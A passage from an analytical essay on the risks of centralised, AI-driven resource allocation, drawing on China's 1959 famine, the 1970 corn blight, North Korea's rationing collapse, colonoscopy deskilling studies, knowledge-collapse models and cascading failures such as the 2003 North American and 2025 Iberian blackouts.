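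Fan and colleagues use this to challenge the idea that the quota system was rigid by design. Procurement had responded to bad harvests before. After the 1954 floods, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain to the province. The system could adjust in 1954 and 1956 but not in 1959, probably because Beijing didn't know it needed to. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that relief in 1954 was not proportional to the losses, so the earlier system was probably only partly flexible.

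One weakness of the test is that it assumes Beijing would have sent help if it had known. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not safely ignore mass deaths among the peasants, who were his political base. But when a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, it told local officials to find solutions themselves. Months later, the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

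According to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), in late 1958 Mao condemned abuses that had already led to starvation and deaths, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. After Lushan, he revived the Leap alongside a new and extremely harsh campaign against "rightists". This is hard to explain as ignorance alone, because he had recognised the harm caused by political pressure before he increased it.

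False reports would also have limited what a flexible quota could achieve. Suppose the government had set District B's quota after the harvest, based on what officials reported. If frightened officials had reported 240 units instead of 160, the quota would have been 140, leaving the district with 20 units instead of the 60 it kept under the fixed quota. Meng and colleagues point out that a fixed quota gave local leaders less to gain by lying. Before the Leap, when they lied, they usually under-reported the harvest to keep more grain. The planners therefore had to choose between old figures and figures that people had an incentive to falsify. Hayek's "man on the spot" knew how much grain there was, but had no price to signal a shortage and no safe way to report it.

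### Other causes of the famine

The quota could cause hunger only if harvests fell short, and they fell for several reasons. The government at first blamed the weather. In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang (2005) describe the collapse as a failure of central planning, in which the state moved resources from farming to industry and took so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work properly. They attribute 61% of the fall in output to policy. Starving people also ate seed and unripe crops, which reduced the next harvest.

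The state gave cities priority for grain. Their population grew rapidly as the government moved workers into industry, and urban rations mostly stayed above subsistence even after the government cut them. The state also kept exporting grain. Net exports reached about 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the decade, and about 2.7 million in 1960. At Meng and colleagues' survival level, the 1959 exports alone would have fed about 50 million people for a year. In *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li use differences in the crops that counties grew to estimate how exports affected death rates, and conclude that excessive exports made the famine worse.

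Another explanation is that ambitious officials took too much grain to win promotion. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that the political rank of provincial leaders accounted for 16.83% of the excess death rate. Meng and colleagues cite this figure as a complement to their own estimate, but it is no longer safe to use. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. The career explanation remains plausible, because *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) tested it again by comparing full and alternate members of the party's Central Committee who ranked close to the dividing line, and still found a difference in how much grain their provinces gave up.

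From 1958, Beijing also applied pressure directly by assigning most counties unrealistic yield targets based on their location. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2019) use the geographic boundaries between targets to estimate their effect, and find that higher targets led to excessive procurement and famine.

Meng and colleagues tested whether political zeal could explain their results. They combined several indicators, such as the extent of earlier purges and participation in communal kitchens, into an index of zeal. A difference of one standard deviation in grain production was associated with a difference of about half a standard deviation in famine mortality, compared with 0.02 standard deviations for the index. Political zeal was, if anything, lower in the more productive provinces.

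This makes local fanaticism a poor explanation for the differences between provinces, but it is much weaker evidence about fanaticism at the centre. If a policy from Beijing raised the death rate equally in every province, comparing provinces would not reveal this common cause, and the statistical method deliberately removes such nationwide changes.

Scholars also dispute how much the centre was to blame. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county data to argue against placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the leadership, though he agrees that the centre's zealotry contributed significantly and that the weather mattered little.

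### Two years to change course

The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after the deadliest months. It sent workers back to their villages and restored some of what collectivisation had taken away, letting families store and cook their own food and plant strips of sweet potatoes. Officials sometimes ignored illegal trading in food.

Mao learned in October 1960 about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died while local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. He then sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his own guards to report on their home villages, apparently because he no longer trusted official reports. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province in early 1961 and found out how false the reports had been.

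Large-scale relief followed that year. The state cut procurement, sent grain to the countryside and switched from exporting to importing, with net grain imports of about 4.5 million tonnes in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961. Yet by Meng and colleagues' figures, the rural population had less grain per head from the 1960 harvest than from the 1959 one. Relief doesn't explain the whole decline in deaths, because some of the most vulnerable people had already died, but the decline is consistent with the evidence that distribution mattered more than the total supply. It also shows that a central allocator can correct its errors quickly once it decides to.

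The government's lasting fix was to take much less grain, which was simpler than improving its forecasts. It largely kept its procurement system, but the state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. In the example above, halving the quotas would have left District A with 86 units and District B with 110. The forecasts would have been just as wrong, but the districts would have had more grain left to absorb the error.

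Meng and colleagues suggest that inflexible procurement may also have contributed to the Soviet famine of 1932–33, when death rates again seem to have been higher in productive regions. They present this as a subject for research. North Korea's famine in the 1990s also occurred under central planning, but there the ration system stopped delivering food.

### How far the case applies to AI

The famine is stronger evidence for the general argument about shared errors than any laboratory result could be, because it happened to a real food supply. One formula applied to every province, harvests fell below its forecasts in many provinces at once, and people had lost most of their other ways of getting food. But it is one case, under a dictatorship in the middle of a political campaign, so it cannot show how likely such a failure would be in a country with a free press, open markets and officials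 who can safely disagree with the government.

Modern technology would help with part of the problem. Satellite images and digital stock records could probably reveal a bad harvest within weeks, whereas Chinese officials needed more than a year. A computer could then recalculate every quota the same day. If slow measurement had been the only fault, an AI allocator with honestly reported data might have prevented most of the deaths that Meng and colleagues attribute to the rule.

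Coerced reporting is a different problem. A model trained on the inflated harvest reports of 1958 would have recommended higher quotas, and a faster model would have done so sooner. An algorithmic allocator has an advantage over Mao's planners because it can check reports against sensors that local officials don't control. But someone still has to decide which sensors to install and which readings to believe, and fear may influence those decisions too.

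Computing power also does not help if the people in charge refuse to change their policies. By late 1958 Mao had heard that people were starving, and in July 1959 his defence minister told him that the harvest figures were false. He would have rejected a better forecast just as he rejected these reports.

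## How fallbacks disappear

When the collectives' grain ran out in 1959, Chinese villagers had little to fall back on, partly because the state had abolished their private plots. Fallbacks can also disappear when nobody wants them to, because the main allocator works well.

Eight years after head office's software began writing orders for the 200 shops, it is very rarely wrong, but the shops have lost fallbacks through decisions that each made sense to the person who made them. The manager who used to ring the miller has retired, and her successor has never ordered flour. The company sold the reserve in the warehouse after an accountant noticed that it cost money every year and that nobody ever used it. The miller closed because the shops ordered flour there only when head office ran short, and one order every few years was not enough to live on. Head office also told managers to stop buying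 outside the system, because their private purchases made the sales data harder to read.

Decisions to drop fallbacks can each be reasonable and still add up to a bad result. Suppose the reserve costs 3 a year and would prevent a loss of 100 if the software failed. With a 5% chance of failure each year, it saves 5 a year on average and is worth keeping. Once better software has cut the chance to 1%, it saves only 1, and the accountant is right to sell it. But the loss would be 100 only if the manager and the miller were there to limit the damage. Without them, the same failure might cost 400, and the reserve would save 4 a year, more than it costs. Somebody would have to repeat the calculation each time another fallback was removed, and the person in charge of the warehouse may not know that the mill has closed.

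### A simple decay model

If a fallback loses a fraction d of its capacity in each year that nobody uses it, the share left after t years is

(1 − d)^t.

If, for illustration, a fallback loses 20% of its remaining capacity each year, half is gone in a little over three years, about 33% remains after five, and 11% remains after ten. Real fallbacks fade at different rates, and some disappear suddenly. A skill fades gradually, a warehouse lasts until someone sells it, and a ban can take effect overnight. Rehearsal would slow the loss but would take resources.

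The model also links the strength of the fallback to the reliability of the main allocator. Suppose the allocator fails with probability q each year, and each failure restores the fallback to full strength because people relearn by doing. The average capacity left when a failure comes is then

q(1 − d) / [1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)].

With d at 20%, and with the fallback having to cover a whole year's need in each failure, the results are:

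| How often the allocator fails | Fallback capacity left at that point | Need that goes unmet in a failure | Unmet need per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 67% | 33% | 16.7% |
| Every 5 years | 44% | 56% | 11.1% |
| Every 20 years | 17% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Every 100 years | 4% | 96% | 1.0% |

The more reliable allocator is still better on average, because going from a failure every five years to one every 20 makes failures four times rarer and each one only about one and a half times as bad. But the average is a poor guide when the resource is food, since most people can survive for a while on 44% of their usual food and hardly anyone can on 17%.

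### The corn blight of 1970

To make hybrid corn (maize), a seed grower crosses two lines and has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. American seed companies used to have workers pull off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. They gave up this method because Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made the work unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. A plant inherits it from its mother, and this type prevents the plant from producing fertile pollen. By 1970, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024), seed companies used it to produce most of the hybrid seed that farmers planted. A farmer could therefore buy different hybrids from different companies and still have the same cytoplasm in every field.

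Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, seldom did much damage in the United States until about 1969, when a new race of the fungus adapted to Texas cytoplasm (Bauer, *The Corn Blight Problem*). There had been some warning. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. Scientists in Wisconsin working on a related disease had also planted lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025).

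The epidemic destroyed 15% or 16% of the national crop, worth about $1 billion then and $8 billion now. The damage was very uneven. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) shows that county yields in the southeast were far worse than expected, while the northern and western corn belt had a normal or good year and made up for part of the loss. The crop's shared weakness made widespread failure possible, but the fungus still had to reach the fields and thrive there.

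The epidemic lasted one year. Seed without Texas cytoplasm still existed, and companies could go back to it. Producing it required workers to pull tassels again, and its hybrids yielded less, but they resisted the disease. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* credits this seed with preventing the loss of the entire hybrid harvest the following year. That probably overstates the seed's effect, because most of the 1970 crop had the vulnerable cytoplasm and the country still harvested about 84% of a normal crop.

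This fallback was unusually good because it hardly decayed. Breeders had kept the older lines, seed multiplies quickly, and people can soon learn to pull tassels. Farms, mills, shops and prices all kept working because only one component had failed. In purely financial terms the older seed was worse, and after another decade of trouble-free Texas cytoplasm, companies might have had less reason to keep it.

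### North Korea's ration system

North Korea closed down the alternatives to state rations decades before the famine of the 1990s. From 1957 the state banned all trade in grain, and it allowed families only tiny plots, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*. Most people got their food from the Public Distribution System, whose ration centres each served 1,500 to 3,000 families. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) puts the share at 60% to 70% of the population. Most farmers instead received a year's grain after the harvest. Some food was sold outside the system, but in 1992 a kilo of rice cost 25 won there, more than 300 times the ration price and about a third of the average monthly wage.

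North Korea's ration system failed slowly. As Soviet aid ended, the state cut rations by 10% after 1987 and another 10% in 1992, and in between it ran a campaign urging people to eat only two meals a day. In 1997 and 1998, a South Korean Buddhist group asked about 1,000 refugees when regular distribution had stopped. Of those who gave a date, 29% said it had stopped by the end of 1993, 64% by the end of 1994, and 94% by the end of 1995. Just over half of the refugees came from two badly hit provinces in the northeast, so supplies may have lasted longer elsewhere.

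In China the villages had starved while the state gave priority to the cities. In North Korea, Haggard and Noland find that the famine fell hardest on workers in the industrial cities of the east coast. Farmers had direct access to the harvest and could hide some of it. Steelworkers had ration cards, which were valid only in their home towns, according to the Wilson Center's *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen?*. In North Hamgyŏng, a northeastern province, 78% of people depended on rations. The capital, Pyongyang, was better protected but still had shortages.

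Refugees' accounts of their own families fit this picture only roughly. They reported that 6% of the soldiers in their families had died, 12% of the office workers, 18% of the manual workers, 24% of the farmers and 46% of the jobless. Haggard and Noland suspect that many of the jobless had worked in factories that now stood idle. Counting the jobless with the manual workers gives a combined figure of 30%, not so far above the farmers' 24%. Some of the jobless may also have been old. Refugees from the worst places can't represent the country, but 89% of those who answered said that urban areas had suffered more.

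The farmers' fallback made things worse for everyone else. As supplies fell, the government tried to take back grain it had already given to farm families, and after the 1995 harvest it cut their yearly ration from 167 kg to 107 kg a person. Farmers responded by harvesting early, hiding grain and working on secret plots. In 1996 about half of a maize crop of 2.3 million tonnes went missing. The World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, thought that hungry people had eaten it in August and September. But the American aid official Andrew Natsios estimated that this much maize would have fed the whole country at a minimal ration for more than three months, so farmers had probably hoarded much of it.

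Other people had to build a fallback from nothing. *Turning Back the Clock* (Noland, 2024) describes how households, workplaces, party offices and even army units began to forage, barter and trade, much of it illegally and some of it with partners in China. Trade in food grew to include household goods, and markets became the main source of food for people outside the elite. No reformer planned this process, which took years, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died in the meantime.

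Suppressing private trade removed a fallback that would have helped many people during the famine, though probably not all of those who died. Legal markets would have given traders a reason to carry grain to the northeast and farmers a reason to sell it openly, but they would not have given a worker in an idle factory the money to buy it. After the famine, hunger depended much more on income, and Haggard and Noland describe a new class of urban poor.

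The state is now dismantling that fallback again. According to Noland, new laws since 2020 require cooperatives, in principle, to hand over nearly all their grain, and state grain shops compete with the markets. Both sides have also tightened security on the Chinese border, so it is unclear whether cross-border trade could help in another famine.

### The dispute over deaths and causes

Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. North Korean officials put it at 220,000. Natsios (1999), in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea*, estimated two to three million, and estimates based on refugee interviews went up to 3.5 million. Using the same demographic model, Goodkind and West (2001) got about 237,000 deaths from official death rates and 2.6 million from the rates that refugees reported. They preferred indirect evidence, which gave about 605,000 deaths based on child malnutrition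 and one million based on death rates from China's famine.

Haggard and Noland also settle on 600,000 to one million deaths, or 3% to 5% of the population. They argue against the highest figures using an estimate from refugee interviews that about 12% of the people in one of the worst-hit provinces died. If 12% of everyone outside the protected groups had died, the total would be just over two million, so a higher figure would mean that the death rate among unprotected people nationwide was higher than in that province. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) later reconstructed the population and estimated only 240,000 to 420,000 famine deaths. They attribute 600,000 to 850,000 deaths to the general decline in living conditions between 1993 and 2008, so part of the disagreement is about when the famine began and ended.

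The causes are also disputed. The government blamed floods and the loss of trade with its old allies. Haggard and Noland reply that food production was already falling before the floods of 1995, and that the state could have bought food abroad or asked for help sooner. When aid did arrive, the state cut its own commercial imports. In 1999 it bought 40 fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan while importing less than 200,000 tonnes of grain commercially. Other scholars think there was too little food for everyone and that the government shared it about as equally as it could. Ration figures for late 1997 and most of 1998 are evidence against equal sharing, since Pyongyang sometimes received nearly twice as much per person as less protected provinces.

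Natsios makes the harsher claim that from 1994 the government deliberately shut off rations to the northeast. Haggard and Noland regard much of the evidence as circumstantial, because transport had broken down and the state was struggling to collect grain at all. But they note that until May 1997 the government insisted on landing food aid on the west coast, although transport links to the east no longer worked.

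Comparing North Korea with the United States is not a clean test of what a fallback is worth, because the United States in 1970 was a rich country that lost a sixth of one crop, while North Korea was a poor one that had lost its main trading partner. But the cases also differ in a way that matters for any allocator, because American seed companies could return to a fallback they had kept, while North Koreans had to reinvent trade when they were already hungry.

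### People who no longer practise

Skill is harder to preserve than seed because it fades without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators, including the hardest cases. Operators take over only when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will never have learned.

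The best-known test with modern AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the software came into routine use and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69).

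The study had no control group and did not assign procedures at random. Once AI was available, doctors may have examined different kinds of patients without it, and the season or other conditions at the centres may also have changed. Losing a fifth of their skill within three months would also be surprisingly fast for doctors this experienced. A change of habit seems at least as likely. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on, and doctors who are used to waiting for a marker may search less carefully when there isn't one.

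Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, with it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

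| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This result is contrary to the Polish study's, but the trial was not a replication. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped, so both results could be right if the effect wears off after doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial also counted polyps of a certain size instead of adenomas. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes everything from a fall to about 23% up to a rise to about 31%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could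 have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

Other results are also evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up over three years of AI use, although practice over that time could have masked a decline there too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

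On this evidence, the claim that AI quickly erodes doctors' skills rests on one study with serious confounders. But the reassuring results shouldn't be applied to allocation, because all these doctors still steered the instrument and examined the bowel themselves while software pointed things out. Bainbridge's argument applies much more directly to a shop manager whose head office does all the ordering, and colonoscopy studies cannot show how fast her skill would fade.

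### When nobody adds to what everybody knows

A retired manager can be replaced as long as someone else still knows how to order flour. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, presents a theoretical model of what happens to this shared knowledge. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative summarises the model in *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

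In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how flour markets work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as what the neighbourhood bakes. People acquire both through the same effort, which also adds a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mostly helps herself, but if she posts the solution on a public forum, she also helps strangers. She gains so little from helping them that it hardly affects how much effort she makes. When AI gives her good advice about her own situation, she has less reason to learn, so she makes less effort and adds less to public knowledge.

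General knowledge also goes out of date, so it needs constant renewal. An example much simpler than their model shows how this can produce a tipping point. Suppose a trade has 100 units of shared knowledge, loses 20% of it a year, and adds 20 units a year through its members' learning. The stock stays at 100. If AI advice cuts the learning to 12 units a year, the stock settles at 60. Now suppose that people with AI advice stop learning once the stock is below 50, because with so little general knowledge their own learning is hardly worth the trouble. If AI advice cuts the learning to 9 units a year instead of 12, the stock drops below 50 in the eleventh year and then shrinks towards zero.

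Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that moderately accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. The advice is still good, but people have lost the general knowledge they need to use it well. An evaluator who tested only the advice would see steady improvement, as with the bakery's forecast.

The conclusion depends on people cutting their learning sharply when AI improves, and on AI adding little to general knowledge. In professions with mandatory training, the model predicts erosion but not collapse. According to the summary, new insights from AI would make collapse less likely, but knowledge would still erode unless this effect were very strong. Large communities with good forums and open archives are also safer, because they pool what they learn more effectively.

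*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) disputes most of these points. It objects that the model treats the division between general and local knowledge as fixed, that AI may well produce general knowledge, and that nobody has measured how strongly people reduce their effort, although the result depends on that number. It also cites a long history of similar alarms about new technology. These objections are strong if the model is read as a forecast, but weaker if it is read as a description of how collapse could happen, which is all that a theoretical model can establish. The evidence so far is only suggestive. Activity has declined on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and on Wikipedia, but this does not show that people know less.

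The proposed remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents until shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of their advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, which seems right, because a government would have to order companies to give worse advice to people who want better advice. The critique recommends better ways of collecting and checking what people know. That would help with knowledge people can write down, but would do less for skills that managers need to practise, such as ordering flour in a shortage.

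## How failures spread in tightly coupled systems

A shop whose own orders were right can still run out of flour because other shops have failed. Suppose four warehouses supply the region, each working at 70% of the most it can ship. If one closes and the others take over its customers, they work at 93% and cope. If a second closes, the last two would have to work at 140%, so they fail as well, although there was nothing wrong with them. If n warehouses share a load equally, each at a fraction u of its capacity, then after k of them fail each survivor has to carry

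u × n/(n − k).

If the warehouses ran at 45% of capacity instead of 70%, the region could lose two of them and still be supplied, but head office would be paying for space it rarely used.

Failures can coincide because a common cause disables several parts directly, or because each part that fails overloads the next. Most large cascades involve both.

### Perrow's two dimensions

Charles Perrow set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted systems on two dimensions, the first of which is how their parts interact. Perrow called interactions linear when they follow an order everyone can see, as on an assembly line, where a stoppage at one station holds up the next. In a system with complex interactions, parts also affect one another in ways that nobody intended and operators can't observe directly,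 for instance because two parts share a power supply.

The second dimension is coupling. A university is loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can postpone the lecture or find a substitute. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, because the steps have a fixed order, the reaction can't be put on hold, and the only slack is what the designers built in.

Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Small faults happen all the time, and when parts interact in complex ways, some faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. Tight coupling lets the resulting failure spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. He called these failures normal accidents because, however rare, they follow from how the system is built. No single fix prevents them, because repairing the faults behind one accident leaves all the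 other combinations, and an added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. When interactions are complex, people close to the fault need to be free to investigate it, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires central control and drilled responses. He thought an organisation could not do both well. A national food allocator with two days of stock would face the same dilemma.

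### The high-reliability reply, and Sagan's comparison

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. They observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In all three, leaders put safety first, and staff trained constantly and checked one another's work. Authority also shifted with the situation. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but during flight operations a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

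The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. He found a long series of close calls, although the absence of accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the high-reliability view. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Some of the dangers came from safety measures themselves, and units often had reasons to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed any organisation could avoid accidents for ever, only that some did much better than theory would suggest.

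Neither view is easy to refute. Perrow gave no way of measuring complexity or coupling, and his supporters can always say that an accident is still to come. But a long safe record may just be luck. Investigations of individual cascades can at least show which faults were ordinary and avoidable, and which arose even though each part was working as designed.

### North America, 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power on the afternoon of August 14, 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the outage affected 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

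The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), oversaw a wider area. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that fits measurements to a model of the grid so that another program can test what would overload if any one line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because nobody had updated it to show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because a second line had shut down in an area supervised by a different coordinator, and MISO's model still showed it as working. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

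FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 14:14. The alarm program stalled on one event, and unprocessed data piled up behind it. When its server failed at 14:41, the software moved automatically to a backup server, as designed. The stalled program moved with it, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The servers paged the company's technicians, who restarted the main server at 15:08 but did not check with the control room whether the alarms worked. Nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped, so they assumed that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility rang at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly shut down, they saw no sign of it on their screens and did not investigate further. None of them told the technicians that something was seriously wrong until 15:42.

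Three major lines touched trees and shut down at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. The common cause was that FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below its lines. The first contact was the trigger. Before that, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components.

From here the failure spread through overload, as with the warehouses. Power from the three lines moved to smaller ones, and 16 of those failed too. At 16:05:57 a protective relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which was loaded to more than 120% of its rating but had not touched anything. Such relays detect short circuits by dividing voltage by current, since a short circuit makes voltage fall and current rise. A severe overload has the same effect. If voltage drops by 10% and current rises by half, the ratio falls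 by 40%, so a relay can disconnect a heavily loaded line that has no short circuit.

Relays of this type then disconnected one overloaded line after another. They were separate devices in several companies' substations, but they applied the same rule. That rule works on ordinary days, but it went wrong on many lines within minutes. The arrangement resembles shared-model allocation, though no AI was involved. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, many to prevent damage from swings in power and voltage.

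The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the cascade. That is about 2.4% of the load eventually affected. Half an hour earlier, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW would probably have been enough. FirstEnergy had no system to disconnect customers automatically, and its operators did not try to do it manually because they did not know there was an emergency for most of the afternoon. After Sammis–Star failed, nobody could have acted fast enough. Some places had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

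Québec escaped almost entirely because it exchanges power with its neighbours through direct-current links, which disturbances cross less easily. This looser coupling is a drawback on ordinary days, because the links can't supply instant help when a neighbour loses a power station.

This blackout is mixed evidence for Perrow's theory of normal accidents. A stalled alarm, a forgotten setting and a missing line status in someone else's area are the kind of combination he had in mind. But FirstEnergy hadn't cut its trees, its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and its control room lacked the wall map that many others had. The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable, and a high-reliability researcher would agree. Perrow did not count accidents caused by plain mismanagement as normal accidents, and his 1984 chart placed power grids among systems that are tightly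 coupled but fairly linear.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Ohio, voltage fell as lines failed, but the Iberian grid collapsed because voltage rose. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls this the first blackout of its kind. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, all of the load in both countries.

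Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Too much of it raises voltage, and long lines that carry little power add to it. Generators can absorb the excess, and operators can also switch on shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb it.

Voltage had been unsteady since about 10:30. In the half hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the network. Operators damped the oscillations with a procedure that Spain and France had agreed, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose. Operators had disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when voltage was low during the oscillations. They now needed the reactors again, but staff had to switch them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

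Other defences were also weak. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced. If such a plant halved its output, it also halved its absorption, regardless of the voltage. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control voltage, but some absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, without penalty. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected to prevent damage.

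| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The failure began when a generator's transformer disconnected. The grid lost the power from the plants behind it, and those plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose and more generators disconnected. Each disconnection protected the generator's own equipment but made conditions worse for the rest. The common cause of the disconnections was weak voltage control across Spain, together with protection settings that in many plants broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. The grid separated from France 24 seconds after the first disconnection.

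Automatic systems in both countries disconnected customers, a measure that would have saved the grid in Ohio. It could not stop this collapse because it is designed for a shortage of power, and this grid had too much voltage. Disconnecting customers also removed equipment that had been absorbing some of the reactive power. A safeguard that suits one kind of failure can be useless in another, and operators had no time to choose a different response.

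The blackout in Portugal and Spain barely affected the rest of Europe, apart from a small area of southern France. This helped the recovery, because operators could restart the grid with power from France and Morocco as well as from hydroelectric plants, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

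*‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that the blackout started an argument about whether Spain depends too much on renewable energy, and that the government and some experts deny that it does. The panel's findings don't fit either position well, because the way wind and solar plants were set up contributed to the blackout, but so did conventional stations and manual switching. The panel says the remedies are already technically feasible.

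### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to other companies. When its data centres in northern Virginia failed for about 15 hours, thousands of sites and apps went down or slowed, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. This is the closest of the three cases to centralised allocation by computer, because the systems that failed assign work to machines.

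AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the address record of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A program connects to DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. An automated process called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for dividing traffic among these machines. Three other processes, called Enactors, put the plans into effect, working independently in separate locations so that one can fail without stopping the updates.

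The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when processes happen to act in a particular order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then met unusual delays and fell far behind.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
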